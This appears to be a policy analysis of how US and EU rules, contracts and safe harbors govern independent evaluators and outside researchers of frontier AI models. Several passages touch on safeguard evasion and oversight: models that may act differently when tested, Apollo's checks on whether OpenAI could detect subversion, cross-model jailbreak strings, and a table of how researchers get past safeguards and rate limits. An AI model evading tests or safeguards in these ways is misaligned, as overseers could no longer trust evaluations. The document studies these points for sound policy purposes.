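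The AI Act also lets outsiders complain, but not about the issues that evaluators of frontier models would most want to raise. Under Article 85, any person or organisation can complain about an AI system, meaning a finished product such as a chatbot. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* does not accept complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that develop general-purpose models, including the duty to evaluate the most capable models and reduce systemic risks.

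Suppose a non-profit finds that a developer released a powerful model without testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The non-profit could not report this failure on the form used for complaints about AI systems, though it could use that form if a chatbot built on the model broke a rule for AI systems.

Article 89(2) gives the right to complain about models only to "downstream providers", companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to explain why they qualify and give enough detail for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a complaint, it must hear the complainant's views before closing the proceedings without a decision against the developer.

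This procedural right belongs to commercial customers, not evaluators. The customers resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's car rental firms, except that a car rental firm can usually buy from another manufacturer. A small software company may depend heavily on one model, and Uuk warned that its supplier could retaliate with worse access or higher prices. The Commission promises to handle complaints confidentially, but companies cannot complain anonymously. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* also reports that a developer can see the case file to defend itself.

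An evaluator could supply test results for a downstream provider's complaint, but it would depend on finding a provider willing to challenge the developer whose model it uses. People with a professional connection to a developer can also use an anonymous whistleblowing tool. Someone on an embedded assessment might qualify, but a researcher who had only used the public product probably would not.

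The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, changed which authority handles some of these complaints. PPC Land reports that it made the AI Office the sole supervisor of certain AI systems, including those in the largest online platforms. The office also gained powers to inspect premises and impose recurring penalties. The Commission's consolidated text marks no changes to Article 92. None of these amendments gives independent evaluators a right to access a model.

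### The code of practice

The EU rules that come closest to requiring a role for independent evaluators are voluntary. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) offers developers of systemic-risk models one way to show compliance with the AI Act. Developers can refuse to sign, as Meta has, and show compliance another way.

Signatories must have qualified independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk and must give them adequate access. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists examples of what evaluators may need to access, such as a model's internal activity, its chains of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

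A developer may do without external evaluators in two situations. One is when its model is "similarly safe" to a model that has already gone through the Code's process, which depends partly on comparable benchmark results. This spares the developer from repeating a full assessment for a minor update. The exemption should be difficult to use for a model that is clearly more capable than earlier ones, because there would be no suitable model to compare it with. However, two models with similar scores may still behave differently, particularly if one detects that it is being tested.

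The other exemption applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. Few organisations can test frontier models, so this could happen often. A developer might also offer terms that a careful evaluator would reject, such as a week of access and no freedom to publish, and then report that nobody was available. The AI Office could ask whether the developer's efforts had been reasonable, but the evaluators who turned the work down have no formal role in that decision.

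Under the Code, signatories also agree to give a number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, and not to retaliate against them for testing or publishing as long as the evaluators follow certain rules. This is the closest any provision in this area comes to an immunity for evaluators. However, signatories set the criteria for which evaluators get access.

The AI Office monitors whether developers follow the Code, so a signatory that gave no outside evaluators access could have to explain why to the Commission. The Code creates an expectation that someone from outside will test the model, but it does not give any particular evaluator a right to do so.

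### The rules compared

| Rule | Access | Disclosure | Objection | Who selects | Who pays | Date of effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Hired auditor gets necessary materials | Developer publishes a summary and redacted report | Anyone may report an incident; officials need not review it | Developer | Developer | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 53 | No audit or guaranteed access | Developer publishes its framework and reports | No duty to answer an evaluator | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1 January 2026 |
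| New York RAISE Act | No audit or guaranteed access | Developer publishes its framework and reports | No duty to answer an evaluator | Not applicable | Not applicable | 1 January 2027 |
| Virginia SB 384 | None; officials study verification bodies | None | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Enacted; study only |
| Great American AI Act | Licensed bodies would audit developers | Not settled | Not settled | Developer, from licensed bodies | Probably the developer | Discussion draft |
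| AI Act, Article 92, and the 2026 regulation | Commission and its experts, up to employee level | No duty to publish findings | Developer may challenge an expert; evaluators have no equivalent | Commission | Commission | Regulation in force 10 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 90 | None directly | Alert goes to the AI Office | Panel may send an alert; Commission may act | Commission appoints the panel | Commission | In force |
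| AI Act, Article 85 | None | None | Anyone may complain about AI systems, but not about model duties | Open to all | Complainant bears its own costs | Complaints tool available since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 89(2) | None | None | Downstream providers may complain, and have a hearing before a case closes | Downstream providers only | Complainant bears its own costs | Complaints channel published 31 July 2026 |
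| EU code of practice | Signatories give evaluators adequate access, with two exemptions | No retaliation for publishing, within limits | None | Developer | Left to the parties | Published July 2025; voluntary |

These differences would matter a good deal to the non-profit in the earlier example, whose ten-day test a developer stopped after three days. In Illinois, the developer would owe the non-profit only what their contract provided, but it would have to summarise the involvement of third-party evaluators when it released the model. If the developer implied that the non-profit had completed its work, the Attorney General might treat that as a misleading statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk.

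In the EU, a developer that had signed the Code might be breaking its promise of adequate access. The non-profit could tell the AI Office, but it could not make a formal complaint about the model unless it was also a downstream provider. If the AI Office took the warning seriously, it could use Article 92 to demand the access the developer had refused. In an urgent case with initial evidence of a breach, the Commission could keep the model off the market. But the Commission might send a different team to finish the test, because the non-profit's recent contract with the developer would count against its independence.

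## Who should decide what evaluators may publish?

An evaluator working inside a developer will see things that the developer wants to keep secret. Neither the Illinois Act nor the EU's rules give the evaluator a right to publish them, so the two sides have to settle the matter by contract. In negotiations with evaluators in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly asked for more control than their public promises had suggested.

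### The promises and the negotiations

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But on 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that findings could reveal trade secrets and that evaluators' staff could take what they learned to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

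According to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators seemed to have changed.

Anthropic replied that the report did not apply to all of its work with evaluators. Evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to conclude and publish. Firms new to Anthropic must get its approval for their reports until they know its models better. OpenAI said it was not seeking a veto over entire reports. It usually cuts confidential details and lets evaluators tell readers if the cuts are large.

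Anthropic has a point that newcomers may well misread a result, but a right to comment on drafts would deal with honest mistakes. A right to approve drafts would let the company block correct reports too. A new firm that hopes to become a trusted evaluator also has a reason not to annoy Anthropic with its first report.

Reuters also saw a contract. According to Stan's paraphrase of it, developers already using the contract let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Those terms would be far more generous than the ones METR and Apollo Research have described, so the paraphrase deserves some caution.

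Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had given a METR team employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the company could not veto the team's conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Both accounts can be right, because a company without a veto over conclusions may still be able to redact the evidence that supports them.

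This is roughly what happened in November. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to tell readers about the cuts, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

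### What Apollo accepted at OpenAI

Apollo Research will publish two reports on its placement at OpenAI. One will cover the incentives that training gives models, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and whether the company could detect subversion. Each will set out Apollo's methods, its conclusions, and the questions it could not assess.

Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. The word "request" leaves open who decides if Apollo refuses. The ban on redacting findings simply for being unfavourable is also hard to enforce, because a record of a failed safeguard may be both embarrassing and confidential.

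The terms are stricter for anything Apollo learns by talking to employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. If Apollo has access to the system's records, it can check them and publish the gap. If the records fall outside its agreed access, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo could report that it sought an attestation and didn't receive one, but presumably not what the engineer said. Readers would know that something was missing but not whether it was trivial.

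There is a reasonable case for the attestation rule. Employees can be wrong or repeat gossip about teams they don't work with, and a published report may give their remarks more authority than they deserve. Staff may also talk more freely if they know their casual comments won't be published. But an evaluator could address most of these concerns by checking what it hears with a second source and giving the company time to correct it. An attestation rule also lets the company withhold confirmation of something true.

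Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions of the assessments unacceptable. Except on attestation, though, Apollo's publication terms are close to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a narrowly defined right to redact sensitive information, leave editorial control with the evaluator, and have the evaluator state whether any redaction matters to its conclusions. They also want detailed public reports at least quarterly.

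### Employees who talk to evaluators

An evaluator's freedom to publish is less useful if employees are afraid to talk to it. About six weeks before OpenAI signed its agreements with Apollo and the others, it dismissed the three researchers who had been involved in the Hugging Face investigation. In CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, a spokesperson said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three answered the allegations in a public letter.

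A company can fairly dismiss employees who pass on secrets without permission, even to someone with good intentions. But the case is likely to make other employees more careful, whoever is right about the facts. An engineer who knows about a faulty monitor has to guess whether answering an evaluator's question falls within "established company procedures", and the safest choice is to say nothing. The attestation rule doesn't help the engineer, because it covers only what Apollo may publish.

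Existing whistleblower laws leave a gap in protection for employees who speak to outside evaluators. California's SB 53, for example, protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities or responsible people within the company, but it does not mention outside evaluators. A developer could solve much of the problem itself by telling staff in writing what they may discuss with each evaluator and promising not to punish honest answers within those limits. A statute could extend the same protection to conversations with evaluators approved by a regulator.

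### Do the reasons for secrecy hold up?

Developers have secrets worth protecting. Anthropic says it cannot publicly share some information about computing power and training, for example, and both it and OpenAI may soon sell shares to the public at enormous valuations. But the risk that an evaluator's staff will carry knowledge to a rival is a poor reason to control reports, because someone can tell a competitor a secret without publishing it. Charnock and colleagues suggest remedies better suited to that risk, such as limiting what evaluators take offsite and agreeing on a cooling-off period before they work elsewhere. A ban on working with two developers at once would do more harm, because METR currently works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other groups could take its place.

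The decision is harder when the information a company wants to keep secret is also evidence of a danger. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk. For example, rivals would like to know how a company uses AI to speed up its own research, and the public has reason to worry about how fast that research is accelerating.

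Some details are too dangerous to publish. If a model gives useful instructions for making a pathogen, an evaluator should report that it did so without printing the instructions. Evaluators already accept this. Apollo Research, for example, tries to keep sensitive information to as few people as is practical and acknowledges that some of its own research could be risky in the wrong hands. Evaluators can still misjudge what is safe to publish, so it makes sense to show the developer a draft first. Giving the developer the final say is harder to justify, because a description of an unfixed weakness may be embarrassing as well as dangerous, and the developer might block it to avoid the embarrassment.

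Developers also worry about lawsuits. Charnock and colleagues note that an embedded assessment may uncover improprieties that expose a company to legal or reputational harm. Avoiding such harm is the weakest reason for cutting material from a public report, since hiding a breach of the law protects the company at the expense of the people the law was meant to protect. But the risk helps explain why a company might refuse to admit evaluators at all. The paper therefore recommends agreeing in advance on clear procedures for publication, redaction, and cases where the law compels an evaluator to disclose what it knows.

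However, readers need evidence as well as conclusions. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so outside scientists should be able to examine the evidence and reach their own view. Cotra, who worked on METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, adds that published evidence would make it easier to tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. She accepts that some redactions are unavoidable. METR's report explained its methods but did not include the prompts or code METR had used.

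A review that METR (2026) published in May illustrates why it matters that readers see an evaluator's evidence as well as its conclusion. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but mostly because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. It found that Anthropic's own report did not adequately support the conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that had problems with its sample size and the framing of its questions, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

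Cotra also wants companies to learn from each other's evidence, but Anthropic told METR that its November redactions were aimed at removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". These aims are partly compatible, because publishing how a company catches misbehaving agents can make its rivals safer, while publishing how it trains models twice as fast would mainly make them faster. A good redaction rule would treat these two kinds of information differently, even though some documents will contain both.

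### One finding under four rules

Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

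This finding is a useful test because it is unfavourable to the developer and depends on confidential figures. The table shows what the public could expect to learn under four possible rules.

| Rule | Who decides | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Developer veto | The developer | Possibly only the original claim, "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Narrow redaction with notice | The developer cuts confidential details; the evaluator keeps its conclusions | The speed-up is close to two, and some of the evidence is missing |
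| Outside arbiter | A neutral expert who reads both versions | The same conclusion, with any evidence the arbiter releases |
| Full report to a regulator, summary to the public | The regulator sees everything; the law says who writes the summary | A short conclusion, and perhaps whether the regulator agrees |

A developer with a veto might still have allowed the finding to be published. Anthropic has let METR publish several criticisms of the company. But under a veto, readers could not tell whether an evaluator had found nothing or had been blocked from publishing what it found. An evaluator might also soften its draft to get it approved.

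METR published the finding under a rule closest to narrow redaction with notice, though Anthropic had the right to redact all non-public information, which is not especially narrow. The arrangement worked fairly well for the conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

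The notice is also useful in itself. In its report on four developers earlier in the year, METR could say that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. Readers can therefore trust that report's published evidence more than the evidence left in the October assessment. But a notice doesn't let anyone check the conclusion. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is when a second opinion would help most.

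An outside arbiter could supply one. It might release the 1.97 figure but withhold the computing data behind it, if it found that the figure would help rivals little and the data would help them a lot. A partial precedent is the redacted report Anthropic published in 2025 on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR (2025) reviewed the redactions and found them justified on balance and accurately marked in the public version. Someone else would have to review METR's own reports. The arbiter would need technical skill, protection from pressure by both sides, and enough time to read the material before the findings went out of date. Few people would qualify, and some of them already work for developers or evaluators.

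The fourth rule would give the full report to an official body and a summary to everyone else. Britain's Parliament is now seeking something similar without a law that provides for it. On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's October assessment. Anthropic replied on 4 December that it could not provide the report or the omitted information (White, 2026, *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). It accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off.

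Byrne (2026), the committee chair, replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. Byrne accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish commercial secrets, but argued that the company could still share them with the committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's argument is strong as far as it goes, since Anthropic had justified the redactions by saying the redacted material would help competitors, and it wouldn't help them if a committee kept it secret. Anthropic could answer that a committee of politicians is more likely to leak than a specialist regulator with secure offices and criminal penalties for disclosure. A statute could provide for such a regulator, but it would also have to specify who writes the public summary, because a developer that wrote its own might again choose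 "not yet by a factor of 2".

These rules can be combined. An evaluator could keep control of its conclusions and flag redactions, an arbiter could settle the few disputes that mattered, and the regulator could receive the full report and act on it even if the public never saw the evidence. The evaluator's own right to publish would still matter, because this arrangement would protect the public less well if the regulator were captured or too busy to read the report.

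### What trade-secret law would require

Under US federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it has economic value because others who could profit from it don't know it. A training method easily meets this definition, but a conclusion such as "the safeguards failed" fits less well, because secrecy mainly protects the company's reputation. A court might still protect the test results behind that conclusion.

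An evaluator who promises confidentiality and then publishes a trade secret can be sued for breach of contract and for misappropriating the secret. A law that said only that evaluators "may publish" could leave them exposed to both claims. To protect them, the law would need to grant immunity from both and override any contract that waived that immunity. In the United States, Congress would probably have to pass such a law, because a state cannot cancel a claim that federal law creates.

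The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 already gives immunity to individuals who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An evaluator's employee could use it to report a suspected crime, but it would not cover a public report, or a report of a serious danger that involved no suspected violation.

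The US Constitution also limits what a statute can do. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, so the government may have to pay compensation if it destroys them by disclosure. Monsanto had given the government test data on its pesticides. The Court found that disclosure could be a taking where the law had promised confidentiality when Monsanto submitted the data, but not where Monsanto had known the government could disclose the data and submitted them anyway to get permission to sell its products.

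A right to publish would therefore be safer if it covered only information evaluators obtained after the law took effect, and if it came with a benefit developers wanted. The comparison with pesticide regulation is imperfect because American developers don't need a federal licence to sell a model. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette companies' secret ingredient lists public, even though the state had a public health reason for it.

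European law leaves legislators more room. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 treats disclosure as lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. It also protects people who reveal misconduct or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. A right for evaluators to publish could fit within these rules, but it would have to be proportionate, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property and the freedom to conduct a business.

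A modest statute would avoid most of these difficulties. It could guarantee evaluators the right to publish their conclusions, describe the limits on their work, and say what kind of evidence the developer withheld. Technical details would stay protected unless an arbiter ordered their release. This would make permanent much of what METR and Apollo now have by contract, and extend it to firms whose reports Anthropic can currently refuse to approve. Some disputes would remain, because rivals may learn something new even from a bare conclusion that a company is improving its models twice as fast as before.

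## What protects researchers whom no developer has invited?

METR and Apollo Research can negotiate over what they publish. An academic, journalist or campaign group that tests a public model uninvited cannot, and must accept the same terms of service as every other customer. The researcher needs only an account to start, but the developer may close it or threaten to sue if it notices the tests.

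### Terms of service and computer-misuse law

Terms of service usually forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards or making it produce harmful material. Developers aim these terms at misuse, but safety testing often involves the same acts. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will help write malware has to ask it to, perhaps hundreds of times, disguising the request in different ways. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that developers' terms let them close a researcher's account without giving a reason or hearing an appeal.

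To the researchers' knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most details to protect people's anonymity, but it describes an investigation by one co-author, the artist Reid Southen, into whether Midjourney's image generator plagiarised existing work. Midjourney banned Southen repeatedly without refunding the subscriptions. It also updated its terms to threaten legal action or a permanent ban for anyone who used the service to try to violate intellectual property rights.

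The threat of a ban also affects what people study. Longpre and colleagues noticed that much independent testing used Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could download the weights and run them without an account. Some researchers also seemed to choose tamer topics. These observations came from informal discussions among people who had kept testing, so they can't show how many others gave up. Social media research provides some evidence, as more than 100 researchers reportedly stopped studying X because they feared Elon Musk would sue them.

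A developer that sued could claim breach of contract. In the United States it might also use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows lawsuits against people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone who may enter part of a system does not go beyond their access merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. This makes it harder to win a case over a cleverly worded prompt, but the Court did not decide whether a contract alone can put part of a system off limits. A researcher who returns under a new name after a ban would probably be in a weaker position.

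The Act also carries criminal penalties. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. But Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting security flaws, says in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone testing a chatbot for racial bias, for example, is not looking for a security flaw. The policy also doesn't stop companies from suing. And some outputs, such as sexual images of children, can be illegal to generate whatever the motive.

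### The copyright exemption

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption for research on bias in generative AI, and supporters asked to extend it to research on "trustworthiness" more broadly. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, the NTIA supported an exemption for AI research, but the Copyright Office recommended against it and the Librarian followed its advice.

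The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considers three barriers that supporters of an exemption had described. The Office refused the exemption mainly because it doubted that section 1201 forbade the research.

| Barrier | How researchers get past it | Why section 1201 probably does not apply |
|---|---|---|
| Account log-in | Open a new account or use a colleague's | Most district courts have held that using valid login details is not circumvention, even without permission |
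| Limits on the rate of queries | Add delays between queries, or switch internet addresses | Adding delays is closer to obeying the limit than to breaking it, and the limits do not effectively control access to a work |
| Safeguards against harmful output | Word prompts cleverly, or train the model further | Countless ordinary prompts pass the safeguards, and the system seems to process a "jailbreak" prompt like any other |

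An exemption from section 1201 would achieve nothing if the section does not apply to the research. The Office concluded that the real obstacle was the companies' control of their platforms, and quoted Longpre and colleagues' own point that legal protection does not prevent account suspensions. It also found no specific example of research that section 1201 had deterred. In one study, the risk of suspension made it impractical to test Baidu's Ernie chatbot at length, but the same researchers tested systems from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

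Although supporters lost, a researcher facing a claim under section 1201 could now cite the Office's analysis in defence. The analysis would not bind a court, however, and the Office stressed that it had thin evidence and was not approving anyone's conduct. Hacking into an authentication system could still break the law.

According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), the Copyright Office suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act. For the next round of exemptions, now under way, the Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* sets 7 December 2026 as the deadline for supporters' evidence on ten proposed classes. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027. Any future petition on AI research would be stronger if it cited a concrete case in which section 1201 itself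 had stopped someone.

### The safe harbor proposal

Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that developers make two voluntary commitments, one against lawsuits and one against account bans.

Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue anyone who tested its systems in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat the research as authorised under computer-misuse law, waive claims under section 1201, and suspend any terms of service that forbade the work. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that the research was done in good faith.

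In return, researchers would report flaws promptly and keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also have to avoid harming users or disrupting the service. If they came across private data, they would stop, report it and delete their copies.

The paper's most important condition is that the developer should not be the sole judge of good faith. Meta and Anthropic already had safe harbors for security research in 2024, but each reserved "final and sole discretion" over who qualified. Such a promise is not an immunity in Hohfeld's sense, because the developer could read an embarrassing result and then decide that the research had been done in bad faith.

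The technical safe harbor would protect researchers' accounts. A developer could let universities or non-profits approve researchers in advance and give them access keys that the developer can trace. The approving organisation would be responsible for any misuse. Meta has used a similar arrangement for social media data, with the University of Michigan as the intermediary. Alternatively, the developer could offer a transparent appeal after a suspension, ideally with independent reviewers, and reinstate researchers who had followed the rules. Advance approval gives researchers more certainty, but a developer could still pick a few friendly organisations and leave out its critics.

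The technical half probably matters more in practice. Longpre and colleagues describe several bans but no case of a developer suing someone who had tested its generative model for safety. A ban also costs a company almost nothing, while a lawsuit is expensive and attracts attention. But if developers adopted only the technical half, a researcher with a cautious university lawyer might still be unable to start.

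### Reporting flaws

A researcher who finds a flaw also has to decide whom to tell. Software companies have long had procedures for this, but in AI expectations were much less clear. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they didn't know whether to warn a company before publishing or whether to publish the prompts that had worked. Some shared their findings only with close contacts.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a system for outside researchers to report flaws in AI models. Researchers would follow agreed rules of conduct and file standardised reports with enough detail for others to reproduce the problem. Developers would run disclosure programmes that gave researchers legal protection and covered a much wider range of flaws than security bugs. Shared infrastructure would then pass each report to every company it might concern.

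Coordination matters because models from different companies often have the same weaknesses. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found strings of odd-looking text that could defeat the safeguards of several chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Bard. A researcher who reported such a string to only one developer would leave the others exposed, and could catch them unprepared by publishing it after the customary 90 days. The 90-day convention also suits conventional software better than models, because developers can usually patch faulty code but may have no complete fix for a jailbreak.

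Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointed out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but has not done the same for AI safety research. In June 2025, the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom from a group of experts, supported safe harbors for third-party evaluators similar to those for security researchers. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang worked on both the report and the 2024 paper, so this endorsement was not entirely independent. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, does not include a safe harbor for outside researchers.

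### What developers have adopted

OpenAI was the first developer to respond to the 2024 proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". Longpre and colleagues thought the scope was still ambiguous, and the word "academic" could exclude a journalist or an artist like Southen. Klyman, Longpre and colleagues found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (February 2025) that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

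The main development since then is a standard text that any company can adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which HackerOne (2026) launched in January 2026. A company that adopts it agrees not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from its terms of service, and to support researchers if a third party sues them over authorised work. HackerOne also advises that a company should not decide alone what counts as good faith, and that it cannot withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne cites the 2025 flaw-reporting paper as one of the works behind the scheme.

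These terms come close to the legal half of the original proposal, but they do not include a promise to keep accounts open, and a company still chooses which of its systems its programme covers. HackerOne's launch announcement names Anthropic as a customer, but neither the announcement nor CyberScoop's report on the launch identifies any frontier developer that had adopted the new safe harbor.

CyberScoop says the developers' own programmes are more tightly controlled. OpenAI selects red-teamers through an application process and commissions their work, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy covers people who look solely for reportable vulnerabilities in its information systems and do no more than they need to prove one exists. That wording fits a search for a leaked password better than a study in which a researcher asks a model the same dangerous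 question 1,000 times to measure how often it answers. Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing.

Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice have also made a limited promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators. An uninvited researcher at the end of 2026 therefore relies on promises that vary by company, and has to read each company's terms to find out which apply.

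### Would a safe harbor shelter malicious users?

Developers have a good reason to hesitate before protecting uninvited researchers. If a company sees someone trying to extract instructions for a nerve agent, it can't tell from the prompts alone whether that person is a toxicologist testing the safeguards or someone who wants to make one. Anyone caught could claim to be a researcher. Waiting to find out would be a serious risk with a capable model, because a single good answer might be enough to help someone make the nerve agent.

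For the legal safe harbor, Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what a person did, which a court could examine afterwards. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to defraud people would have broken the rules and lost protection. The safe harbor would also leave criminal law in place. This answer is convincing, since the threat of a lawsuit is unlikely to be holding malicious users back, and terms of service probably deter universities more than criminals.

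The case for protecting researchers is weaker for account bans, because a later ruling cannot take back what the model has already revealed. The risk depends largely on which version of the technical safe harbor a company adopts, though neither requires it to ignore dangerous prompts from a stranger. If users can appeal after a suspension, the company can still cut off a suspicious user at once, and a malicious user gains little more than the chance to appeal. Advance approval lets a researcher continue without interruption, but only after an outside organisation has verified the researcher's identity.

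An approved researcher's key could still be stolen, a university might check applicants carelessly, and somebody has to pay for the reviews. A developer could reasonably exclude the most dangerous biological and chemical questions from the general scheme and reserve them for specialists working in secure conditions. The same restrictions would be harder to justify for research on bias, plagiarism or bad medical advice, where a successful test gives the researcher nothing dangerous.

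### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

A safe harbor protects people who use what is already public, but it does not give them access to the developer's records. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from online platforms, and it is probably the closest existing model for a statutory right held by independent researchers. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least about 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of the population. Article 40 requires these companies to give data to "vetted researchers" who study systemic risks, such as threats to elections, public health or children.

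The process has several steps:

1. The researcher applies through an online portal to a national regulator, known as a Digital Services Coordinator. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that for platforms based in Ireland, researchers can apply to the Irish regulator directly or go through the regulator in their own country. The Irish regulator makes the final assessment either way.
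2. The regulator checks seven conditions. The applicant must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose who funds the work, and be able to keep the data secure. The request must be necessary and proportionate, the research must concern systemic risks or the measures against them, and the researcher must promise to publish the results free of charge.
3. If the application passes, the regulator sends the platform a formal request for the data.
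4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can do so only because it does not have the data, or because access would seriously endanger its security or confidential information. It must suggest another way to meet the request.
5. The regulator rules on the suggestion within 15 days, and the platform must then provide access.

The regulator can end access if the researcher stops meeting the conditions. Mondaq, a legal news site, describes this continuing supervision as an unusual demand on the Irish regulator, which must also judge whether each project would help people understand systemic risks.

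Unlike voluntary access, this arrangement does not let the platform choose the researcher or refuse access because it expects to dislike the findings. However, the platform's duty begins only when the regulator makes a request, so the researcher depends on the regulator instead. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that EU case law has not settled whether private parties can enforce the Act in court.

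### A slow first year

The detailed rules took effect at the end of October 2025. By 20 May 2026, researchers had filed almost 50 requests, but nobody had yet obtained data, according to a Commission official quoted in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026). The official said that regulators were getting closer to granting access after a difficult start. The Commission and several national regulators had met the platforms the day before to prepare for the first requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026).

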